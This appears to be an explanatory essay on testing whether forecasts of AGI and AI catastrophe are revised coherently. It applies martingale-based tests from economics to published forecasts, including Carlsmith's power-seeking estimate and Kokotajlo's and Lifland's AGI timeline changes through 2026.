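How years without AGI affect the conditional forecast depends on when AGI might arrive. Suppose that if progress is fast, half of the 90% chance of AGI by 2040 falls before 2033, and that if progress is slow, only 5 points of the 30% chance do. January 2033 comes without AGI, and the forecaster has had no other news, not even about the pace of progress. Her probability of AGI by 2040 drops from 60% to 47%, and her probability of AGI by 2040 followed by doom drops from 15% to 11%. But her probability of doom *given* AGI by 2040 drops only from 25% to 23%. This smaller drop occurs because the absence of AGI suggests that progress is slow, and she thinks slow progress is safer.

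Quiet years would leave the conditional answer unchanged if the risk didn't depend on the pace of progress or the date of arrival, and would raise it if she thought late arrivals were more dangerous. If 2040 ends without AGI, the question lapses because its condition is then false. Once AGI arrives in time, the condition is met and she is left with an ordinary p(doom).

### Conditional questions after the tournament

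After the tournament, the organisers surveyed some of the participants again, asking them to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. For this survey, AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar reports how likely the same groups thought AGI by 2070 was.

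| Median among those who answered the later survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (from the tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar notes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100 when they assumed AGI. But the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later question didn't specify a cause. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from *any* cause as 1%, the same as their later estimate assuming AGI. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change of question, although many respondents probably had AI in mind both times.

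The deadline mattered more here than it seemed to in AI Impacts' survey. Moving it from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' answer but raised the experts' by only one point.

The figures also show how a p(doom) can rise without anyone thinking that AGI is more dangerous. We can treat the superforecasters' medians as one person's view and read them all as being about extinction from AI. Her overall probability of extinction by 2100 is then 0.225%. Of this, 0.13% comes from the case in which AGI arrives by 2070, because she gives that case a 13% chance and a 1% risk of extinction. The other 0.095% implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by 2070. If her probability of AGI by 2070 rises to 50% and both conditional risks stay the same, her overall probability more than doubles, to about 0.55%.

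### Carlsmith's revision

Published revisions of a p(doom) with a clear deadline are rare. One comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each assuming the ones before it:

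| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
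| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. The deadline was still 2070, so conservation of expected evidence applies to the change.

The passage of time can't explain the rise. If the 5% had been spread evenly over the period, a year without catastrophe would have lowered it by about a tenth of a percentage point. The rise isn't itself a sign of incoherence either. A coherent forecaster at 5% can think there is up to a 50% chance that her estimate will be 10% or more a year later, as long as it would otherwise fall close to zero.

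Earlier timelines alone would not have raised Carlsmith's six-premise estimate above 10%. He didn't publish new probabilities for the premises, but even if he had become certain of the first, which concerns timelines, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. At least one of his other probabilities must have gone up, unless he was also counting scenarios outside the argument, for which he had suggested adding a percentage point or two.

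Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Someone who says 10% on a gloomy day, knowing that she usually says less, expects her next answer to be lower. This violates conservation of expected evidence, but more because she reports her opinion inconsistently than because she mishandles evidence. The revised figure is just outside Carlsmith's range, so it probably reflects more than a change of mood.

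Carlsmith also stressed that his numbers were for 2070 in particular, and that they would be higher for a later date or if one assumed that sufficiently advanced systems are developed. Under his own premises, his original estimate rises from 5% to 7.9% if such systems are assumed to become possible by 2070. If someone had quoted the first figure in 2021 and the second in 2022, Carlsmith would have seemed to grow more worried even if his views had stayed the same.

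### From 10% to 20%

Suppose someone says her p(doom) rose from 10% to 20% over the past year. What she must have learned depends on which question she was answering.

- **Doom by 2040.** She may have changed her mind only about timing. If she puts the risk from AGI at 25%, raising her probability of AGI by 2040 from 40% to 80% takes her from 10% to 20%.
- **Doom given AGI by 2040.** She now thinks that AGI arriving by then would be more dangerous. This might be because she has learned that progress is fast.
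- **Doom ever.** If she was already nearly sure that AGI would arrive eventually, an earlier date matters only if she thinks early AGI is more dangerous.
- **Doom within the next hundred years.** The window has moved by a year, but this could explain the rise only if she gave the year that entered it a hazard of at least 11%.

She may also have switched from counting only extinction to counting permanent disempowerment, in which case she needn't have learned anything.

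Her expectations about the future are also hard to judge without knowing which question she is answering. Suppose she adds that she expects her number to be 30% next year, averaging over everything she might learn. If she means doom ever, or doom by a fixed date, she has contradicted herself and should say 30% now. If she means doom within the next hundred years, her expected answer can rise only by the probability she gives to doom in the one year added to the end of the period, which could hardly be ten points. If she means doom given AGI by 2040, she may be coherent, provided she thinks that news making AGI by 2040 less likely would also make it look more dangerous.

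## How to test a record of forecasts for incoherence

Economists and statisticians have devised several tests for incoherence, but all require a series of probabilities for one unchanging claim. AGI forecasters often publish a median date or the probability of AGI within the next ten years instead, so we first have to convert their forecasts into probabilities for a fixed claim.

### Converting answers to a fixed date

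A ten-year probability given in January 2028 and an eleven-year probability given in January 2027 both run to the end of 2037. If a forecaster gave both ten-year and eleven-year figures in 2027, we should therefore compare her 2028 ten-year figure with her 2027 eleven-year figure rather than her 2027 ten-year figure.

In both January 2027 and January 2028, the forecaster with a constant 10% annual hazard gives a 65.1% probability of AGI within ten years. But her eleven-year figure in 2027, which also ran to the end of 2037, was 68.6%. She has therefore lowered her probability of AGI by that date by 3.5 points, exactly as a year without AGI requires. If she had said 67% in 2028, her ten-year figure would have risen by about two points, although her probability of AGI by the end of 2037 would have fallen.

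Few people give eleven-year probabilities, so we usually have to interpolate. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance within ten years and 70% within twenty, her eleven-year figure must lie between 40% and 70%. Spreading the extra 30 points evenly over the second decade gives 43%. Assuming a constant hazard over that decade gives 44%, from the survival function:

S(11) = S(10)^0.9 × S(20)^0.1

The choice of interpolation method matters more in the middle of the decade, where the two methods give 55% and about 58% for fifteen years. If a revision is smaller than the gap between two reasonable interpolations, we can't tell whether it happened.

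A forecaster whose median date for AGI is the end of 2035 gives it a 50% chance by then, so her median is also a fixed-date probability. To find out how she has revised that probability, we need at least one point besides the median from her later forecast. Suppose that in January 2027 she gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. A year later, with no AGI, she gives 10% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2037. Interpolating between her new answers gives about 39% to 41% for the end of 2035, down from 50%. Her original 10% covered all the years through 2029, so she gave 2027 at most a 10% chance, and the passage of time alone could have lowered her figure only to 44.4%. The remaining four to six points must reflect discouraging news.

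If a forecaster publishes only a median, we learn the direction of a revision but not its size. A later median means that her probability of the event happening by the old date has dropped below 50%.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, apply the same conversion to forecasts of any quantity. They choose a threshold and track the probability that the quantity will fall below it. They call this sequence of probabilities a threshold martingale. If the threshold is a percentile of the first forecast, the starting probability is known. For example, if the threshold is a forecaster's first median AGI date, the sequence starts at 50%.

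A conditional p(doom), such as the probability of doom given AGI by 2040, needs a different conversion. We multiply it by the probability of AGI by 2040 to get the probability that both happen, which we can test like any other fixed claim.

Economists have mostly worked on the opposite conversion, from fixed dates to a fixed horizon. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks each quarter about growth and inflation in the current and next calendar years, so the horizon shrinks from one survey to the next. But policymakers often want to look a constant distance ahead. In *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts*, Rossi, Ganics and Sekhposyan combine the forecasts for the two years into one. They choose the weights that make the combined forecast as well calibrated as possible, so that about a tenth of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. This requires many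 past outcomes, and there are none for AGI, so we can't check an interpolation this way.

Economists now call successive forecasts of one event "fixed-event" and forecasts made a constant distance ahead "fixed-horizon", but older papers may use these terms differently. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) used "Fixed Horizon" for successive forecasts of the same event, so their method applies to "AGI by the end of 2030" but not directly to "AGI within ten years".

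### Do past revisions predict later ones?

Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major economic forecasters and to their consensus forecast. They concluded that forecasters adjusted slowly to shocks, perhaps because large, rapid changes would have made them look inconsistent.

The test is simple. Let rₜ be the latest revision, pₜ − pₜ₋₁, and fit a line that predicts it from the revision before:

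rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error

A coherent forecaster's next revision must average zero given everything she knows, including her last revision, so a and b should both be zero, apart from chance. If b is 0.4, a ten-point rise tends to be followed by another rise of four points, and she should have made at least some of that second rise straight away. If b is negative, she tends to reverse part of each revision.

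Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of them. If forecasters had used their information fully, we would expect about half to be negative.

Later work suggests a more complicated picture. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, studied monthly forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2020, using 33,589 observations from 72 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey. They estimated b for the individuals and for the consensus:

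| Forecast | Individual forecasters | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| Unemployment | −0.11 | 0.40 |

The individuals overreacted slightly, while the consensus of the same survey looked very sluggish. Averaging forecasts from people who respond to news differently can produce this difference, so a sluggish consensus doesn't show that its members are sluggish. The individual results also varied with the horizon. For GDP forecasts made nine to fifteen months before the end of the target year, the coefficients were positive, which suggests underreaction.

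Lahiri and Zhao also found that 37% of revisions to GDP forecasts were zero, with the share reaching 80% at short horizons. Unchanged forecasts are common in AGI records too. Forecasters report GDP growth to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so some of the zeros could hide small revisions, but allowing for this made almost no difference to the estimates. Forecasts that people had just revised were no more accurate than the full set, so an unchanged number isn't good evidence that someone has stopped paying attention.

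Even a clear positive correlation does not by itself show smoothing, and a negative one does not by itself show overreaction. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions*, treat each forecast as a statistical model's output plus the expert's intuition. They show that the sign of the correlation depends on how the intuition changes over time and how it relates to the news.

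The study of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus used a version of this test with daily changes and found that a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. The test was workable there because the study had thousands of revisions. Someone who has published six forecasts of AGI by a given date has made five revisions, which provide only four pairs to fit the line through, so a single encouraging year could determine the result.

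We should run the test on probabilities, not on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which some forecasters prefer. Suppose a forecaster is at 10% and will move to either 1% or 19%, with equal chances. Her average probability stays at 10%, but her average log-odds fall to the equivalent of about 4.6%, so an analyst working in log-odds would find a downward drift in a coherent record.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

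A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to an answer. Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test. They define *movement* as the sum of a forecaster's squared revisions, and her *uncertainty* at any moment as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

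expected value of Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected value of [p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)]

The proof takes one step at a time. If p is the present forecast and p′ the next one, a little algebra shows that:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and she expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for the whole period. Someone who swings from 40% to 60% and back ten times has a movement of 0.8 but ends up as uncertain as she started. Conversely, a forecaster can become very confident with hardly any movement.

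If the record continues until the question is settled, the final uncertainty is zero, so total movement should average p₀(1 − p₀). For a question that starts at 50%, this is 0.25. Foster and Stine use the same total to check their threshold martingales. In their experience, movement exceeds the expected total more often than it falls below it.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of forecast:

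| Source of forecasts | Events | Movement as a share of the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 120% |
| An algorithm from the website Fangraphs, forecasting baseball games | 11,753 | 93% |
| Prices on Betfair, a sports betting market | 286,257 | 105% |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. The organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have weakened their incentive to be careful. Random errors in the reported numbers could also have raised the figure, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a forecaster at 50% would need a typical error of 13 points to explain it, which they consider implausible. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a 0.71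 correlation with excess movement in the second half.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) reports an experiment in which people treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, but made too little of strong evidence. Prices of sports bets and S&P 500 options showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far away and each piece of news carried little information about it, and too little as the outcome approached. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, we should expect them to overreact to most news about AI, because a single product launch or benchmark result is usually weak evidence about a date decades away.

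The test needs much more data than one person's record of AGI forecasts contains. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true limit is nearer 1.3. A ten-point revision adds only 0.01, so reaching 1.3 would take about 130 of them. We also can't infer incoherence from too little movement in a single record, because a coherent forecaster can approach the right answer in tiny steps.

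Pooling many questions helps. One rule of thumb is to use ordinary significance tests only when total movement is at least 3. A coherent forecaster whose questions start at 50% would need about twelve settled questions to reach that. Asking one person about AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040 doesn't count as three independent questions, since the same news moves all three answers.

The test can't detect any mistake in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. It is also poor at detecting a bad starting probability. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster handled evidence perfectly but started at 60% when the right figure was 50%. With 100 records, their test detected this error about 6% of the time, while checking whether the average revision was zero detected it about half the time. The low detection rate is an advantage here, because we are testing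 for incoherence and this forecaster was coherent but wrong.

Movement in someone's expected (mean) AGI date is harder to judge. A forecaster whose expected date is 28 years away can be 99% sure that tomorrow it will be only eight years away, as long as she gives a 1% chance to it being 2,008 years away. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, if we know nothing about the range of possible values, then for any sequence of expected values, some coherent forecaster could have been almost certain to report it. AGI can't arrive in the past, which limits how likely large moves to a later date can be, but there is no similar limit on moves to an earlier one.

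We can still run the test if the forecaster tells us how uncertain she is about the date, because the expected squared movement of her mean must equal the expected fall in its variance. If her standard deviation is ten years, her variance is 100, so the squared movements of her mean date should add up to no more than 100 on average. Four moves of five years each would reach that limit. Ten moves of ten years each would add up to 1,000, and the chance of that much movement should be at most 10% by her own forecast.

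### How far a forecast can climb

A third test looks at the highest point of a record. If a coherent forecaster starts at p, then for any higher figure q:

probability that her forecast ever reaches q or more ≤ p / q

To see why, we can stop following her the first time her forecast reaches q, or at the deadline if it never does. Her forecast when we stop must average p. It is at least q in the histories where it reached q and at least zero in the others, so the chance of reaching q, multiplied by q, can't exceed p.

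Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance should think there is at most a 20% chance that she will ever give it 50% or more. This includes the cases where AGI arrives in time and her forecast goes to 100%. By the same argument applied to the probability of *no* AGI, the chance that a forecast falls from p to q or below is at most (1 − p) / (1 − q). For the forecaster who starts at 34.4% for AGI by the end of 2030, the chance of falling to 10% or below is at most 65.6% divided by 90%, or 72.9%. This is exactly the chance she gave to three years passing without AGI.

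The bound is most useful for large changes over a long record. A person whose forecast rises from 2% to 60% should have given that rise at most a one-in-thirty chance. She may have seen extraordinary news, but she may also have started too low or overreacted. One rise from 10% to 50% is unremarkable, but the chance that six of ten unrelated forecasts starting at 10% would later reach 50% is below 1%.

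A hundred people who all raise their AGI forecasts fivefold may provide little more evidence than one person, because they have all seen the same AI systems appear. The bound covers every date after the start of the record, so we can look for the highest point after the fact. But we can't also choose the lowest point as the start, because almost any forecast that has moved up and down will seem to have climbed too far if we measure from its low.

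For a rolling question, we should replace p with the forecaster's first probability for the last deadline the window reaches. For ten-year forecasts made from January 2027 to January 2031, that is her January 2027 probability of AGI by the end of 2040.

### Records in which AGI has not arrived

All three tests average over everything that could have happened, but every record of AGI forecasts so far comes from histories in which AGI hasn't arrived. A coherent forecaster can therefore fail them.

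On the quiet path of the forecaster with the 10% hazard, her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 34.4% to 27.1%, 19%, 10% and 0%. Her squared revisions add up to only 0.030, while her uncertainty falls by 0.226. She seems to have moved 13% as much as she should have, which looks like extreme stubbornness. The table adds the histories that her record leaves out:

| What happens | Her probability for it in January 2027 | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
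|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 10.0% | 0.430 | 0.226 |
| AGI arrives in 2028 | 9.0% | 0.537 | 0.226 |
| AGI arrives in 2029 | 8.1% | 0.668 | 0.226 |
| AGI arrives in 2030 | 7.3% | 0.830 | 0.226 |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 65.6% | 0.030 | 0.226 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.226 | 0.226 |

When we include the cases where the forecast event happens, the expected movement in the forecasts exactly equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Most of that expected movement comes from jumps to 100% that haven't happened.

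The same path fails Nordhaus's test badly. Each fall is 1.11 times the previous one, so b is 1.11 instead of zero. This happens because the record never includes the jump to 100% that would balance the falls.

For forecasts above 50%, a quiet year has the opposite effect on the movement test. When her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 65.1% to 61.3%, it gets closer to 50%, so her uncertainty increases. Because her forecast moved and she became less certain, the test suggests that she is overreacting.

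More frequent forecasts don't solve the problem. Augenblick and Rabin warn that a long series of tiny movements in the same direction can lead an ordinary significance test to reject a coherent forecaster with arbitrarily high confidence. Monthly figures for AGI by 2030 would produce such a series. Leaving out the outcomes can matter in practice too. In the volunteers' forecasts of world events, it raised movement from 120% to 132% of the fall in uncertainty.

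One solution is to test a conditional probability, like the one that helped to explain the Kyiv forecasts. Suppose we are looking back from January 2031 and there is still no AGI. For each earlier forecast, we can work out the probability of AGI by some later year *given that it had not arrived by now*:

[P(AGI by the later year) − P(AGI by now)] / [1 − P(AGI by now)]

Both probabilities come from the old forecast. For every forecast in the record, "now" means the date the record ends. This conditional probability is a martingale if we average only over the histories without AGI by January 2031, and our record comes from one of those histories. We can therefore run all three tests on it without leaving anything out.

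For the forecaster with the 10% hazard, the conditional probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is 41% every January. It shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so she passes the test. A forecaster whose conditional probability went from 41% to 60% and then to 30% would have been responding to other news, and we could then ask whether she had responded too much.

Forecasters rarely state their probabilities for years that have since passed, but we can often put limits on what those probabilities were. If someone's median in 2027 was the end of 2035, and she gave at most a 10% chance to AGI by the end of 2030, then her probability of AGI by the end of 2035, conditional on no AGI by the end of 2030, was between 44.4% and 50%. If in January 2031 she gives a 47% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, we have no reason to think that she has changed her mind.

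### Errors in the stated number

Random errors in a coherent forecaster's stated numbers make her look too quick to update, the opposite of the effect that missing arrivals can have. If a gloomy mood raises one answer, the next will probably be lower, so Nordhaus's test shows a negative correlation between successive revisions. The movement test also counts both changes, although she has learned nothing. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the apparent excess movement for each revision. With a typical error of five percentage points, ten revisions add 0.05, which is more than half the expected total movement of 0.09 for a coherent forecaster who starts at 10%.

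Research on language models has run into this problem. *Martingale Score* uses a regression of each change in a model's belief on the belief it started with:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The score, β₁, should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, debatable opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model estimated the probability expressed in each step of the reasoning.

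When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type had positive scores. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts of events and 0.10 for the debatable opinions. A score of 0.04 means that a belief of 80% tends to rise by 2.4 points more per step than a belief of 20%. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate answers, so the measure seems to detect a real fault in reasoning.

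Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that errors in the starting belief bias the measure. An error that makes the starting belief look too high also makes the next change look too low, so even a perfectly rational agent gets a negative score, which looks like overreaction. They found a similar bias in the movement test and corrected both.

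They then tested five newer models, which chose chemical and biological experiments to run, saw the results and chose again. After the correction, the models still overreacted to new data at every step, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding of entrenchment, because the models in the earlier experiments were mostly reasoning about information they already had, while these kept receiving new data. Independent errors also push the score down, so they can't explain the positive scores in the earlier work.

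But a positive score can come from missing arrivals. Our coherent forecaster scores 0.11 on her quiet path because her forecast falls less when it is high than when it is low. That is nearly three times the language models' average on forecasting questions. An analyst who applied the measure to AGI forecasts would call her entrenched.

For human forecasters, we can estimate the errors by asking the same question twice within a few days, when there has been almost no news. The average squared difference between the two answers estimates 2σ², the amount to subtract for each revision. This estimate will be too low if people remember their first answer or if their moods last longer than a few days. Rounding seems to matter less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by only 0.1%, and rounding to the nearest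 10% raised it by about 9%. The direction of the effect varied between simulations, so we can't correct for it without knowing how the forecaster rounds and what kind of evidence she receives.

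## Two forecasters' AGI dates from 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each man's AGI medians up to January 2026, with the reasons they could recall. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Where a forecast names only a year, the tables use the middle of that year, following the group's convention.

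| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | 52 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | 10 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |
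| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 |

| Lifland's forecast | Median | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.2 |

Kokotajlo's first three entries are weaker than the rest. The group guessed the first two medians from probabilities he gave for 2040. The third is for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how things turn out. That point might come before AGI, so some of the apparent twenty-year move during 2020 may come from the change in question.

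From December 2022 to January 2025, one forecaster kept his median date for AGI at 2027, so the wait until that date shrank by two years in about two years. A forecaster who thought AGI very unlikely in 2023 and 2024 would also have kept the same date. In 2025 the wait grew from 2.5 years to 4.9, because his median moved about three and a half years later while one year passed.

### How far a quiet 2025 could have moved the date

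If Kokotajlo had learned nothing in 2025 except that AGI hadn't arrived, his median would have moved later at a rate equal to the hazard at the time divided by the hazard at the median. He didn't publish those hazards in January 2025. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he said that his median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in April, while 2027 was still his most likely year. If 2027 was also his most likely year in January, he thought AGI was no more likely to arrive in 2025 than in 2027.

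Let x be the probability he gave to AGI arriving in 2025. When 2025 passes without AGI, 1 − x of his original probability remains, and the new median splits that in half. The median therefore moves later from the middle of 2027, passing x/2 of the original probability. If he spread the probability for 2027 evenly over the year, the second half of 2027 holds at least x/2, so the new median still falls in 2027, at most half a year after the old one.

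| Chances for 2025, 2026 and 2027, as of January 2025 | Median after a quiet 2025 | Slip in years | Left for news to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | August 2027 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | End of 2027 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 24%, 18%, 14% (constant hazard) | Mid-2028 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 30%, 14%, 12%, then 8% and 7% | Early 2029 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The last two rows can't have been his view if 2027 was his most likely year, since both make 2025 the likeliest. For the quiet year to explain the whole slip, he would have needed something even more lopsided, such as a 30% chance of AGI in 2025 and only 15% for the three and a half years after mid-2027. So at least three of the three and a half years came from something other than the calendar. (If by "2027" he meant the end of that year, the total slip was nearer three years, and most of it still needs another explanation.)

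Lifland's case is similar. His median AGI date shifted later by three and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. With a constant hazard rate, nine months without AGI would have shifted it by only nine months.

### The reasons they gave

Kokotajlo's median moved in four steps. The first, in February 2025, made it a year later within about a month, which is too fast for the passage of time to explain. He said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps", in which they estimate when AI will master a benchmark and then add time for what the benchmark leaves out. He suspected he found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

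New arguments are hard to account for in the theory of conditioning, because a perfectly coherent person would already have drawn every conclusion her evidence supports. Real forecasters haven't, so a new argument can surprise them the way an observation can.

The second step, in August, added a year and a half. Kokotajlo had been talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and broadly agreed with his view. Kokotajlo probably had in mind Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be unusually fast, and the piece explains that it had not been.

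This kind of news can move a median much further than the absence of AGI alone. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that 2025 will bring unusually fast progress. If it does, she will give AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and if it doesn't, 25%. Her probability now is 50%, so her median is the end of 2027. If 2025 turns out to be ordinary, her probability falls to 25% and her median could move years later, even if she never thought AGI might arrive in 2025. She is coherent because a fast year would have raised her probability by the same 25 percentage points.

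In November, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and moved to "around 2030". In January 2026 he settled on December 2030, shortly after the group released a new forecasting model. That model extrapolates AI capabilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives some weight to cruder methods, such as extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, which would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031.

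Lifland's reasons are more mixed. In July 2022 he said that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of language models. That kind of surprise justifies a large revision. But he has forgotten exactly why he moved his date from 2050 to 2038, and he thinks he then moved it to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2025 he moved it later, mostly because of corrections to the group's old model and then early results from its new one.

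He had tried to allow for such corrections. In April 2025 two versions of the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. He said 2030, because the model might be mistaken or incomplete. Conservation of expected evidence requires such an allowance from anyone who expects to find that their model's dates are too early. By November he had still moved his AGI median later by four years, so either the corrections surprised him or his allowance was too small.

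### Probabilities for a fixed date

The group's list includes two of Kokotajlo's probabilities for AGI by 2040, 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. The questions differed slightly, since the first was about AI reaching parity with humans and the second about high-level machine intelligence. He later published whole probability distributions, but his August 2021 median of 2029 is enough to show that his probability for 2040 had passed 50% by then.

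A coherent forecaster who starts at probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching q. Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI by 2040 was 30% in 2018, so he should have given it at most a 60% chance of ever reaching 50%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 90%. Its rise to 50% is therefore unremarkable, even if it has since climbed to 90%.

An earlier deadline makes his record look more surprising. If we spread the 30% from 2018 over the years to 2040 at a constant hazard, about 15% falls before the end of 2027. By December 2022, his median was in 2027, so his probability of AGI by the end of that year had passed 50%. The bound on the chance of such a rise is about 30%, or lower if in 2018 he thought the hazard would increase. But we chose 2027 because we know how early his median became, so the result is less surprising than it looks.

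Lifland has a fixed-date series too. In 2021 his views roughly matched a slightly more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He gave about 20% in July 2022, and by mid-2024 his median was 2035, which implies about 50% by 2036. A coherent forecaster who starts slightly above 10% has at most a little over a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. Lifland could easily have been coherent and seen a run of surprises, but similar climbs by even a few more forecasters with independent evidence would look suspicious.

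We can also check the 2025 change in Kokotajlo's median by comparing his probabilities of AGI by a fixed date, the end of 2028. When his median was 2028, that probability was at least about 50%. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that it was only 27% once his median had reached 2030. For the passage of time without AGI to explain the whole fall, he must have originally given AGI a nearly one-in-three chance of arriving between the two forecasts, since (0.50 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) is 0.315. If he had given it a 10% chance, the probability would have fallen only to about 44%.

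### The press reports of January 2026

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* authors had moved their forecast to a later date. The AI Futures Project replied that the articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post contained substantial errors.

The central mistake was comparing different kinds of summary. Some reports compared 2027, the authors' old *most likely year*, with Kokotajlo's new *median* or with the new model's output when every input takes its median value. That output can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulations.

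| Comparison for Kokotajlo | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old most likely year and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Median both times | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Most likely year both times | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

Every article except Inc's also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site said the default settings were Lifland's. Since Lifland's median was January 2035, confusing the two men could add another four years to the apparent delay. Some articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The AI Futures Project said they never were, but admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

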